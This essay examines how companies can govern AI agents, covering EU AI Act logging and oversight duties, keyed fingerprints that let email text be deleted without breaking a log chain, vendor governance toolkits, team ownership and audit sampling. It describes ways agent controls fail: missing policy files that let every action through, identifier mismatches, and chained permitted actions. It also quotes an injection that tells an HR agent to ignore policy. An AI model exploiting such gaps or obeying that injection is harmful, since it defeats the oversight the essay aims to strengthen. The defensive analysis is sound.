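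Two international standards set requirements for how a company manages information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and AI (ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023). Independent auditors can certify a company against either. The standards share a common structure, so one programme of internal audits and management reviews can serve both, which is good evidence for the extension view. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society. For example, a leak of customer data would concern both standards, while a properly authorised email that distressed its recipient would mainly concern ISO/IEC 42001.

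### What an action record would satisfy

The table compares these demands with what a complete, genuine action record provides. The AI Act entries apply only to high-risk systems, except the one on staff understanding. The FINRA and Singapore entries are mostly recommendations.

| Duty or recommendation | Source | Effect of the action record |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically | Article 12 | Met for tool calls, if the system itself produces the record |
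| Keep logs for at least six months | Article 26 | Met on the same condition, if the company stores them long enough |
| Track the agent's actions and decisions | FINRA | Met |
| Make tampering detectable | Bengio and colleagues | Met |
| Monitor the system, suspend it and report incidents | Article 26 | Helped, because the record supplies evidence but people must act on it |
| Let people override or stop the system | Article 14 | Helped, because the record proves that someone intervened |
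| Supervise in a way that suits the business | FINRA | Helped |
| Keep the agent's reasoning and rejected plans | Bengio and colleagues | Untouched, since these come from the developer's software |
| Assess the effects on people before use | ISO/IEC 42001 | Untouched |
| Appoint competent overseers with real authority | Article 26 | Untouched |
| Inform workers and people affected by decisions | Article 26 | Untouched |
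| Use relevant and representative input data | Article 26 | Untouched |
| Support staff's understanding of AI | European Union | Untouched |

A log of an agent's actions is most useful for meeting record-keeping duties. Most of the duties it does not address arise before the agent first acts, when there is nothing to record. A company with a perfect log could therefore still breach Article 26 of the EU AI Act on the first day, because it had not told its workers about the system or had assigned an untrained person to oversee it.

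### Whether the law requires evidence for every action

Henri Sirkkavaara argues in *Article 14 at runtime* that companies must prove oversight of agents action by action, because approving a model before use reveals little about the sequences of tool calls it will make later. On this reading, companies need to record, for every consequential action, the decision to allow it, send it to a person or refuse it, and the reason for that decision. Totals and averages would not be enough. Keeping this record at the control point would then be close to a legal requirement.

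The split payment and the bulk export support the engineering argument, but the Act's text does not fully support the legal one. Article 14 governs how providers design a system, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint overseers. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 requires people to check individual results only for biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule requiring approval or evidence for every action of every high-risk system, but they did not. The duties on logs and oversight cover a whole system during its use, so the Act does not rely on approving a model once.

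Part of Article 14 does favour Sirkkavaara. Overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation". Nobody can reverse an email after a stranger has read it, so a person can override it only if something holds it before it goes out. For actions like this, overseers must be able to intervene in each one, even though the Act doesn't require them to do so every time. A company that kept only daily totals would also struggle to identify which email had presented a risk.

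Remy Wehrung objected that regulators supervise banks by relying on clear responsibility and the ability to audit important actions, not by watching every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara replied that banks do score every transaction as it happens and send a small share to a person. Either approach could be proportionate under Article 14, depending on what the agent can do. Sirkkavaara also asked whether independent assessors want records for each action, session or day, and called this the largest uncertainty that deployers mention.

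Keeping evidence for each action may still be wise. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives the example of a payment that takes a few seconds. The company may later have to show which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it, and a monthly summary would not include those details.

### Detailed records and data minimisation

Records that are more useful to auditors are likely to contain more personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A company whose agents send 40,000 external emails a month would hold the text of 240,000 emails after six months, plus any customer records captured in its traces. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that such logs attract attackers and need their own protection.

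This conflict comes mainly from companies wanting to investigate complaints about what an email meant, not from the AI Act. Article 12 doesn't require logs to include the full text of messages, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 26 doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Deleting everything wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with it.

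A company can reduce the conflict by storing the facts about an action separately from its content. It might keep the time, rule, decision and approver for three years, but the text for only six months. The long-lived entry would hold a fingerprint of the text:

F = H_k(m)

where m is the email, k is a secret key and H_k is a hash function that uses the key. The hash chain covers F and not m, so the company can delete the email without breaking the chain. If the customer complains in the ninth month and still has the message, an auditor can compute its fingerprint and compare it with F. A match shows that this was the text the manager approved. The key matters because an email may have only a few likely versions, such as a positive or negative test result, and anyone could compute an ordinary fingerprint for each and see which one matched.

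If neither side still has the email, F can't recover it, and nobody can judge whether it identified the customer. The company could check messages for private details before deleting them and keep only the findings, but a later auditor would have to trust that check. It could also suspend deletion as soon as someone complains, which helps only if the complaint arrives before the email is deleted.

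Other methods limit who can read the data while it exists. The company can replace customers' names with codes and store the list that matches codes to names separately. It can also encrypt each customer's messages with a different key and destroy that key when it has to erase the data, which makes any backup copies unreadable too. But coded entries are still personal data if the company can link them back to a customer, so they need a purpose and a deletion date too. The security team can build all of this, but somebody with legal knowledge has to justify how long the company needs each field.

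### How regulators classify the subject

The EU mostly treats high-risk agents as a product safety issue. A provider has to define the system's intended purpose, put it through a conformity assessment, attach the CE mark that many electrical goods and toys carry, and monitor it after sale. The law firm Steptoe confirms that EU law has no dedicated regime for agents and instead applies several overlapping ones. Product safety is broader than security because it also covers harm that occurs without an attack.

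FINRA's approach is the clearest evidence that agent governance can be part of ordinary supervision. It holds a brokerage firm responsible for an agent under the same rule that covers the rest of the firm's business. Similarly, financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 of the EU AI Act by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

The American standards work is closer to security, since it emphasises identity, authorisation and isolation. Much of Singapore's and China's guidance on agents also comes from cyber-security bodies. Bengio and colleagues find that least privilege is one of the clearest areas of agreement between countries. If these controls belong to security, governments do not seem to need a new field to write them.

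There is also evidence that governments are starting to treat agents as a separate subject. Singapore has a framework for them. Bengio and colleagues argue that agents' ability to act produces distinct risks and failure modes. China has gone furthest, with a 2026 guide from its internet regulator that calls for a central platform to register agents and record each one's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A control point inside one company could not provide such a register. Even so, rules specific to agents need not lead to specialist departments. Article 26 of the EU AI Act expressly lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources when they implement human oversight.

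## Separate teams and separate software

The EU AI Act lets companies organise human oversight as they like, so it does not specify which team should govern their agents or what software that team should use. A company that treats agent governance as separate from security may have to pay for new products, staff or both.

### What companies can buy

A full set of governance software for agents has six main parts. A registry lists the approved agents and the tools they may use. An identity system gives each agent its own credentials. A gateway carries traffic between agents and other systems, and a policy engine decides what the gateway lets through. An approval system sends some requests to a person, and an evidence store keeps records.

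Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a suite of this kind. To set it up for the email case, an administrator would give the agent an identity, register the mail server and the outside service as approved destinations, and write rules that let the agent reach them. Google blocks any connection that no rule allows. The administrator would then configure a filter that scans prompts and tool responses for hidden instructions and sensitive data. They could also add "semantic" policies, which are business rules written in plain language. The last step is to set up the gateway. Companies can start some controls in audit mode, which shows how the system evaluates requests without enforcing the results. Until a company switches to enforcement, those controls only log requests.

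Microsoft released a free alternative in April. Its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes seven packages, including a policy engine that intercepts every action, an identity system, a kill switch and a tool that grades compliance. Microsoft calls the whole toolkit "runtime security". The company based the design on operating systems, software that secures traffic between a company's programs, and methods engineers use to keep large websites running. Microsoft found that adapting these worked better than starting from scratch.

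Most of the parts have a clear predecessor, although the line between an existing tool and an adapted one is a matter of judgement:

| Component | Earlier equivalent | What the agent version adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Inventory of software and services | Each agent's owner, purpose and permitted tools | Adapted |
| Identity | Accounts and certificates for people and programs | A link to the person the agent acts for | Existing, with some adaptation |
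| Gateway | Gateway for requests between programs | The ability to read tool calls | Adapted |
| Policy engine: access rules | Access-management services | Rules that name agents and tools | Existing |
| Policy engine: plain-language rules | None in ordinary access control | Judgements about what a tool call means | New |
| Approvals | Workflow and ticketing software | Approval of one exact action | Adapted |
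| Evidence store | Storage for security logs | The authority, rule and decision behind each action | Adapted |

Vendors can reuse their existing identity systems for agents. Google gives agents the same kind of identifier that it gives other software. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* describes an arrangement in which an agent can have an ordinary Microsoft 365 account, a directory profile and a place in the organisation chart.

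The plain-language rules are the newest component and also the most disputed. A rule such as "do not email customers about their health" covers cases that nobody could list in advance, but some software has to interpret it, and a language model can misread it or be misled by a hidden instruction. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that security policy should be decided by configuration, never by inference. The essay also makes one of the fullest cases for a new stack, and its author's company, Redpanda, is building infrastructure for agents. It argues that companies have only fragments, mostly designed for human users, which nobody has assembled into a coherent whole. It compares agents with cloud computing, which led to an industry of cloud security products. That comparison supports new products but not a separate discipline, since cloud security is still a branch of security.

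The same essay argues more persuasively that a governance layer confined to one vendor's platform leaves the company's other agents ungoverned. Google's gateway can check only the traffic a company routes through it. If the sales team rents agents from another supplier, the company may want a neutral product that covers both platforms. This is a reason to buy software that works across platforms, and it applies equally to a product sold as security.

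### Questions that come with a product

Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, a post from November 2026, divides governance into four questions: what principles an agent must obey, what knowledge it may use and trust, which model should handle each request, and what the agent decided and did. Microsoft answers the first with a product called Guardrails, though it sounds like a question for a company's executives. Guardrails can check the user's request, the tool call, the tool's response and the agent's output, and the post explains which menu to use.

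In Microsoft's example, someone tells an HR agent to ignore company policy and retrieve a colleague's salary. Guardrails can block the request once somebody has decided who may see salaries. Microsoft's product also depends on earlier decisions when it retrieves documents, because it follows the permissions and sensitivity labels that staff have given them.

Microsoft acknowledges this in *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which describes its open-source toolkit as "enforcement infrastructure" and not a "turnkey compliance solution". The toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. As of May 2026, the toolkit also did not connect actions that were each permitted, so an agent could read a customer list and then post it to a public channel. Microsoft was working on both problems. Fixing the log requires the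 outcome closure described earlier, and preventing the public post requires a rule that takes the agent's earlier actions into account, so the toolkit does not yet provide everything that an auditor or a control point needs.

### Three possible homes

OpenAI addresses its guide to security chiefs, and its checklist assigns them most of the tasks. They keep the inventory of agents, rank each agent by the harm it could still do with its controls in place, and set the conditions for giving it more access. OpenAI also wants them to review an agent again when it gains new tools, data or autonomy. The main advantage of this arrangement is speed, because the people who notice a leak can also stop the agent.

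But many companies have no security chief. In Deloitte's research on how AI is changing the role, 49% of organisations reported having one in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. Even in companies that have one, the security team may be unable to judge whether an email to a bereaved customer was tactful.

A second possibility is a dedicated office. *The Chief AI Officer* (Dayaratna, 2026) argues for a single executive who is accountable for the strategy, outcomes, risk and scale of a company's AI. This executive could see the company's total exposure, which separate product teams can't. But they would be responsible both for making agents profitable and for deciding when they are too dangerous to use. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) warns against a similar conflict of interest, arguing that the people who control how agents are designed should not be those who gain most when nobody scrutinises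 the design. It recommends oversight by a board's risk committee, internal auditors or an outside firm.

Microsoft itself has a governance team within Microsoft Digital, its internal technology organisation, which is a more modest arrangement than a new executive. Microsoft says the team's main challenges include keeping privileged information from the wrong users, stopping employees from creating agents that break company policy, and keeping an inventory. An IT or security department could take on all three, so the team is evidence that a very large company finds specialists useful, but not that they need their own department.

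The third arrangement divides the work so that each group makes the decisions it understands. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) recommends that technology, legal, compliance and business leaders set policies together within the company's existing risk structures, and warns against parallel "shadow" functions. In the email case, the customer-service director could own the agent, lawyers could decide what it may disclose, platform engineers could run it, and the security team could run the control point.

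Sharing can also lead each team to assume that another is responsible. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which security, development, engineering and IT teams shared responsibility for deciding how agents log in to systems. No team clearly owned the decision, and some organisations couldn't identify an owner at all. As a result, 43% of organisations used a shared or generic account for agents, and 31% let agents work under a person's identity (respondents could give more than one answer). An investigator at such a company might find the account that sent the email but be unable to tell which agent or person had used it.

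Shared ownership can therefore work only if each decision is assigned to a named person. Teams using Microsoft's toolkit, for example, can keep its rules in text files. The consultancy Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* predicts that most teams will find it harder to settle who owns those files than to run the engine that enforces the rules.

Small companies can't create a separate office to govern agents, and may not need to. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a minimum set of measures for them, including a register of agents, an audit trail, an incident process and a kill switch. It also proposes that each agent have a business owner and a technical owner. Even a company with two people can have one decide what the agent is for and the other configure it.

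### The three lines

Large organisations usually divide this kind of work according to a standard called the three-lines model. The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and own its risks. The second line, typically risk and compliance specialists, advises them and challenges their decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two. IIA (2020), a position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors, revised an older version called the "three lines of defense". In its version, management covers the first two lines, internal audit provides independent assurance, and the governing body, usually the board, is ultimately accountable.

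The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests how an AI developer could apply the older version. The research team is the first line and reports to the chief executive. The second line can include the risk, legal, compliance, technical safety and security teams and reports to the board or its risk committee. Internal audit reports to the board or its audit committee, so an executive whose project fails an audit can't simply suppress the finding.

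Agents make the security team's place in this model awkward. The profile puts security in the second line, where it would challenge the people who run the agents, but a security team that operates the control point is also doing first-line work. If its rule lets a private email through, the team has made a first-line mistake that the second line is responsible for finding. To deal with this, a company can have engineers run the gateway while the security team sets requirements and tests it, or it can let security run everything and have another group challenge it.

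The three-lines model has also failed in practice. Separating teams doesn't ensure that the people in them are competent or willing to object. *New Perspective On The Three Lines of Defense* (2020), by the consultancy Advisense, reports criticisms that the model creates rigid silos and distracts companies from deciding which risks are worth taking. It also mentions scandals at organisations that had three clear lines.

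Separation of duties is a narrower rule that stops one person from controlling every step of a sensitive transaction. For example, an employee who can add a supplier to the payment system should not also be able to approve that supplier's invoices. Jing's system applied the rule to software, with an auditor whose log the agent could not write to. The rule can also apply to the people around the agent: the same person should not be able to write a rule, put it into the control point and certify that it worked.

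### Should the operators judge their own record?

Security staff have to read the control point's record every day to spot attacks and fix faulty rules. It is much more doubtful whether the company should also count their reading as proof that its agents behaved properly.

Microsoft's list of limitations describes what happens if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load the policy files. The toolkit allows every action by default, while the dashboard still shows the status "governed". In the email case, every message would go out, and signed log entries would accurately record that the control point had allowed it. The people who set up the system have good reason to believe the dashboard, but an independent auditor could discover the problem in minutes by sending one email that the rules forbid. Microsoft planned to add a warning, and companies can already check for missing policies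 with a command, but they have to remember to run it.

Independence helps even though nobody in this example is dishonest, because people tend to check what they expected to go wrong, and the omission came from something the team had not expected. A more familiar problem is that a security chief who reports many failures makes their own department look bad.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) extends the argument to an imagined organisation in which agents fill the jobs, from the chief executive down. It argues that evidence is weaker if the working agents, logs, signing keys and audit all sit in one trust domain, meaning that whoever controls one can influence the others. An audit agent that shares an administrator with the agents it examines would be separate in name only. Zhao and colleagues apply much the same test to human teams, so putting the auditor in a separate team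 makes little difference if the security team can still edit the log.

Independent review does not require a second control point. An internal auditor can draw a random sample from the existing record and read the emails. If a share p of all emails breaks the policy, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of emails break the policy, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including a violation. If only one email in a thousand does, the same sample has less than a 6% chance, and the auditor would need about 3,000 emails to reach 95%. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of reading. Sampling therefore takes much longer to find rare failures than common ones. It also can't find emails that bypassed the control point.

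*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) separates the people who produce evidence from those who verify it and those who rule on it. Model-risk, audit and finance staff verify the evidence, while boards or governance committees set the thresholds and settle conflicts. All of them use the same evidence and the same method for assessing it. The paper rejects a central governance authority because anyone who captured it would compromise every judgement at once. It describes these layers of responsibility as familiar from enterprise risk management.

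People outside the company may need access as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a control system "an internal control" if outsiders have no access to it and "accountability" if they do. The customer whose details leaked has little reason to trust an investigation kept inside the company, however many teams took part.

### Arguments for and against separation

Independence is the best argument for putting some of the work outside the security team. Another is knowledge of the business, since the people who can judge a contract or a supplier rarely work in security.

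The other argument for a separate team is that many failures involve no attacker. Forrester argues that companies designed credentials, logs and approval steps for software that follows instructions, not for agents that reason as they go. The consultancy Bain warns that an agent can pass every test of whether a system is running and still produce plausible work that nobody asked for. A security team that mainly looks for intruders may not check for this. But the problem is the team's remit, and a company can widen that or ask the agent's business owner to check the agent's work.

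The arguments against separation are strongest for software. Suppose a company already has a gateway that lets its invoice agent pay up to $2,000, and a new governance office buys a second product with a limit of $1,000. If the agent requests a $1,500 payment, the gateway records it as allowed, then the second product blocks it and records it as denied. Both entries are true, but an auditor can't tell from either one alone whether the supplier got the money. If the company later lowers the limit to $500 in one product and forgets the other, its records will also contain conflicting versions of the policy.

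Two products may identify the same agent differently. As of May 2026, Microsoft's toolkit used one form of agent identifier in its Python and .NET versions and another in TypeScript, Rust and Go. A rule written for the first form did not match agents with the second, so depending on the default, an agent could escape a prohibition or lose a permission it was meant to have. Microsoft planned to adopt a single form, but products from rival vendors are likely to differ more than versions of one company's toolkit.

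A separate office that controls no software can write policies that never take effect. Bain observes that a rule enforced by a platform applies to every agent every time, whereas a policy document applies "only when someone remembers to check it". It therefore wants controls built into the platform, a risk specialist in each priority team, and compliance staff who set minimum requirements early instead of arriving at the end to approve or refuse. The specialists can then be independent of the project without having their own policy engine.

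These arguments favor separate teams using shared software. Duplicate engines and records create conflicts that somebody has to resolve, while a second reader of the same record can find mistakes the first missed. A company gets most of the benefits of separation by sharing the software and dividing the authority over it.

### What surveys can show

The most widely quoted figure on agent governance comes from Deloitte's report, in which 21% of companies said they had "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents". Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, half from IT and half from other parts of the business. All their organisations already used AI every day, so the sample leaves out companies that had barely started.

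Deloitte prints the questions behind many of its charts but not the one behind this figure, and its report does not define "mature". A later Deloitte article says the other companies lack things such as clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails, but nothing shows that respondents saw this list. One respondent might have taken "mature" to mean a working control point, and another a committee that meets every quarter.

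The sample of 3,235 is large, but its size doesn't make the leaders' answers more accurate. If it were random, the figure would be within about 1.4 percentage points of what leaders in general would say, whether or not they were right. Respondents had to influence or manage their organisation's AI work to take part, so many were rating something they had helped to build. Only 23% of the companies used agents even moderately, so most respondents were rating their governance of a technology their companies hardly used. The answers are also more than a year old.

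An organisation can even score higher on a self-assessment because it knows less about its own AI tools. Deloitte interviewed an AI leader who discovered that their organisation had no clear inventory of the AI tools it was running. That leader would presumably now give a low score, while a leader who had never checked could honestly give a high one.

Other surveys produce different numbers because their questions differ. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) reports a study by Saviynt, which sells identity software. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access and what they were authorised to do. CIO Dive reported an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives in which 70% thought teams were deploying AI faster than IT could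 track it. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. These surveys show that many executives are worried, but they can't show which companies' agents cause less harm.

No published study appears to compare outcomes between the three arrangements. Deloitte comes closest, stating that companies whose senior leaders actively shape AI governance get "significantly greater business value" than those that leave it to technical teams. It gives no figures, and business value is a different outcome from fewer leaks or faster investigations. The link could also arise because leaders take more interest in AI that is already succeeding.

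A useful study would count confirmed incidents per million actions and measure how long each company took to find them. It would compare companies of similar size and risk, since a bank with a separate governance office may have one because its agents do more dangerous work. Someone outside the companies would need to count the incidents, because a company with better monitoring will find more of its own failures and look worse.

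### Who gains from each definition

Without such evidence, much of the advice comes from sellers. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a review of 46 vendors and product families, finds that "AI governance" can mean at least four jobs: running a company's AI programme, testing particular models and applications, authorising decisions, and detecting attacks. Vendors in each area can therefore claim to sell governance. Frontier advises buyers that products shown on the same screen don't necessarily use the same policy model.

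Companies' definitions of governance closely match the products they sell. Okta calls identity infrastructure "both the problem and the solution". Arcade places governance at the tool call, where its own software runs. According to The Unattested Agent, monitoring vendors tell customers they are already covered. Compliance products offer grades and reports mapped to particular laws, which makes governance look like a matter of coverage. Each company describes a real part of the problem but exaggerates by treating that part as the whole.

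The advice on staffing also comes from organisations with an interest in it. Microsoft paid for the document that argues for a chief AI officer, and it sells products that such an officer would probably buy. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if security chiefs see governing them as an extension of familiar work. Deloitte and Bain earn money from helping companies reorganise, and the Institute of Internal Auditors represents internal auditors, whom its model puts in the third line. These interests don't make the advice wrong. Microsoft's list of defects in its own toolkit, for example, runs against the company's interest and is more useful than most independent commentary.

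The conflict is strongest where one seller provides both the control and the assurance that it works. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* describes a product that enforces safety controls, tests them, and confirms in a compliance view that every control is in place. Having all three together is convenient, and the view may well reveal missing settings. But Microsoft supplies both the view and the controls, so a mistaken assumption in one could easily be present in the other. A company's auditors can reduce that risk by trying a few forbidden actions themselves and comparing the results with the compliance view.
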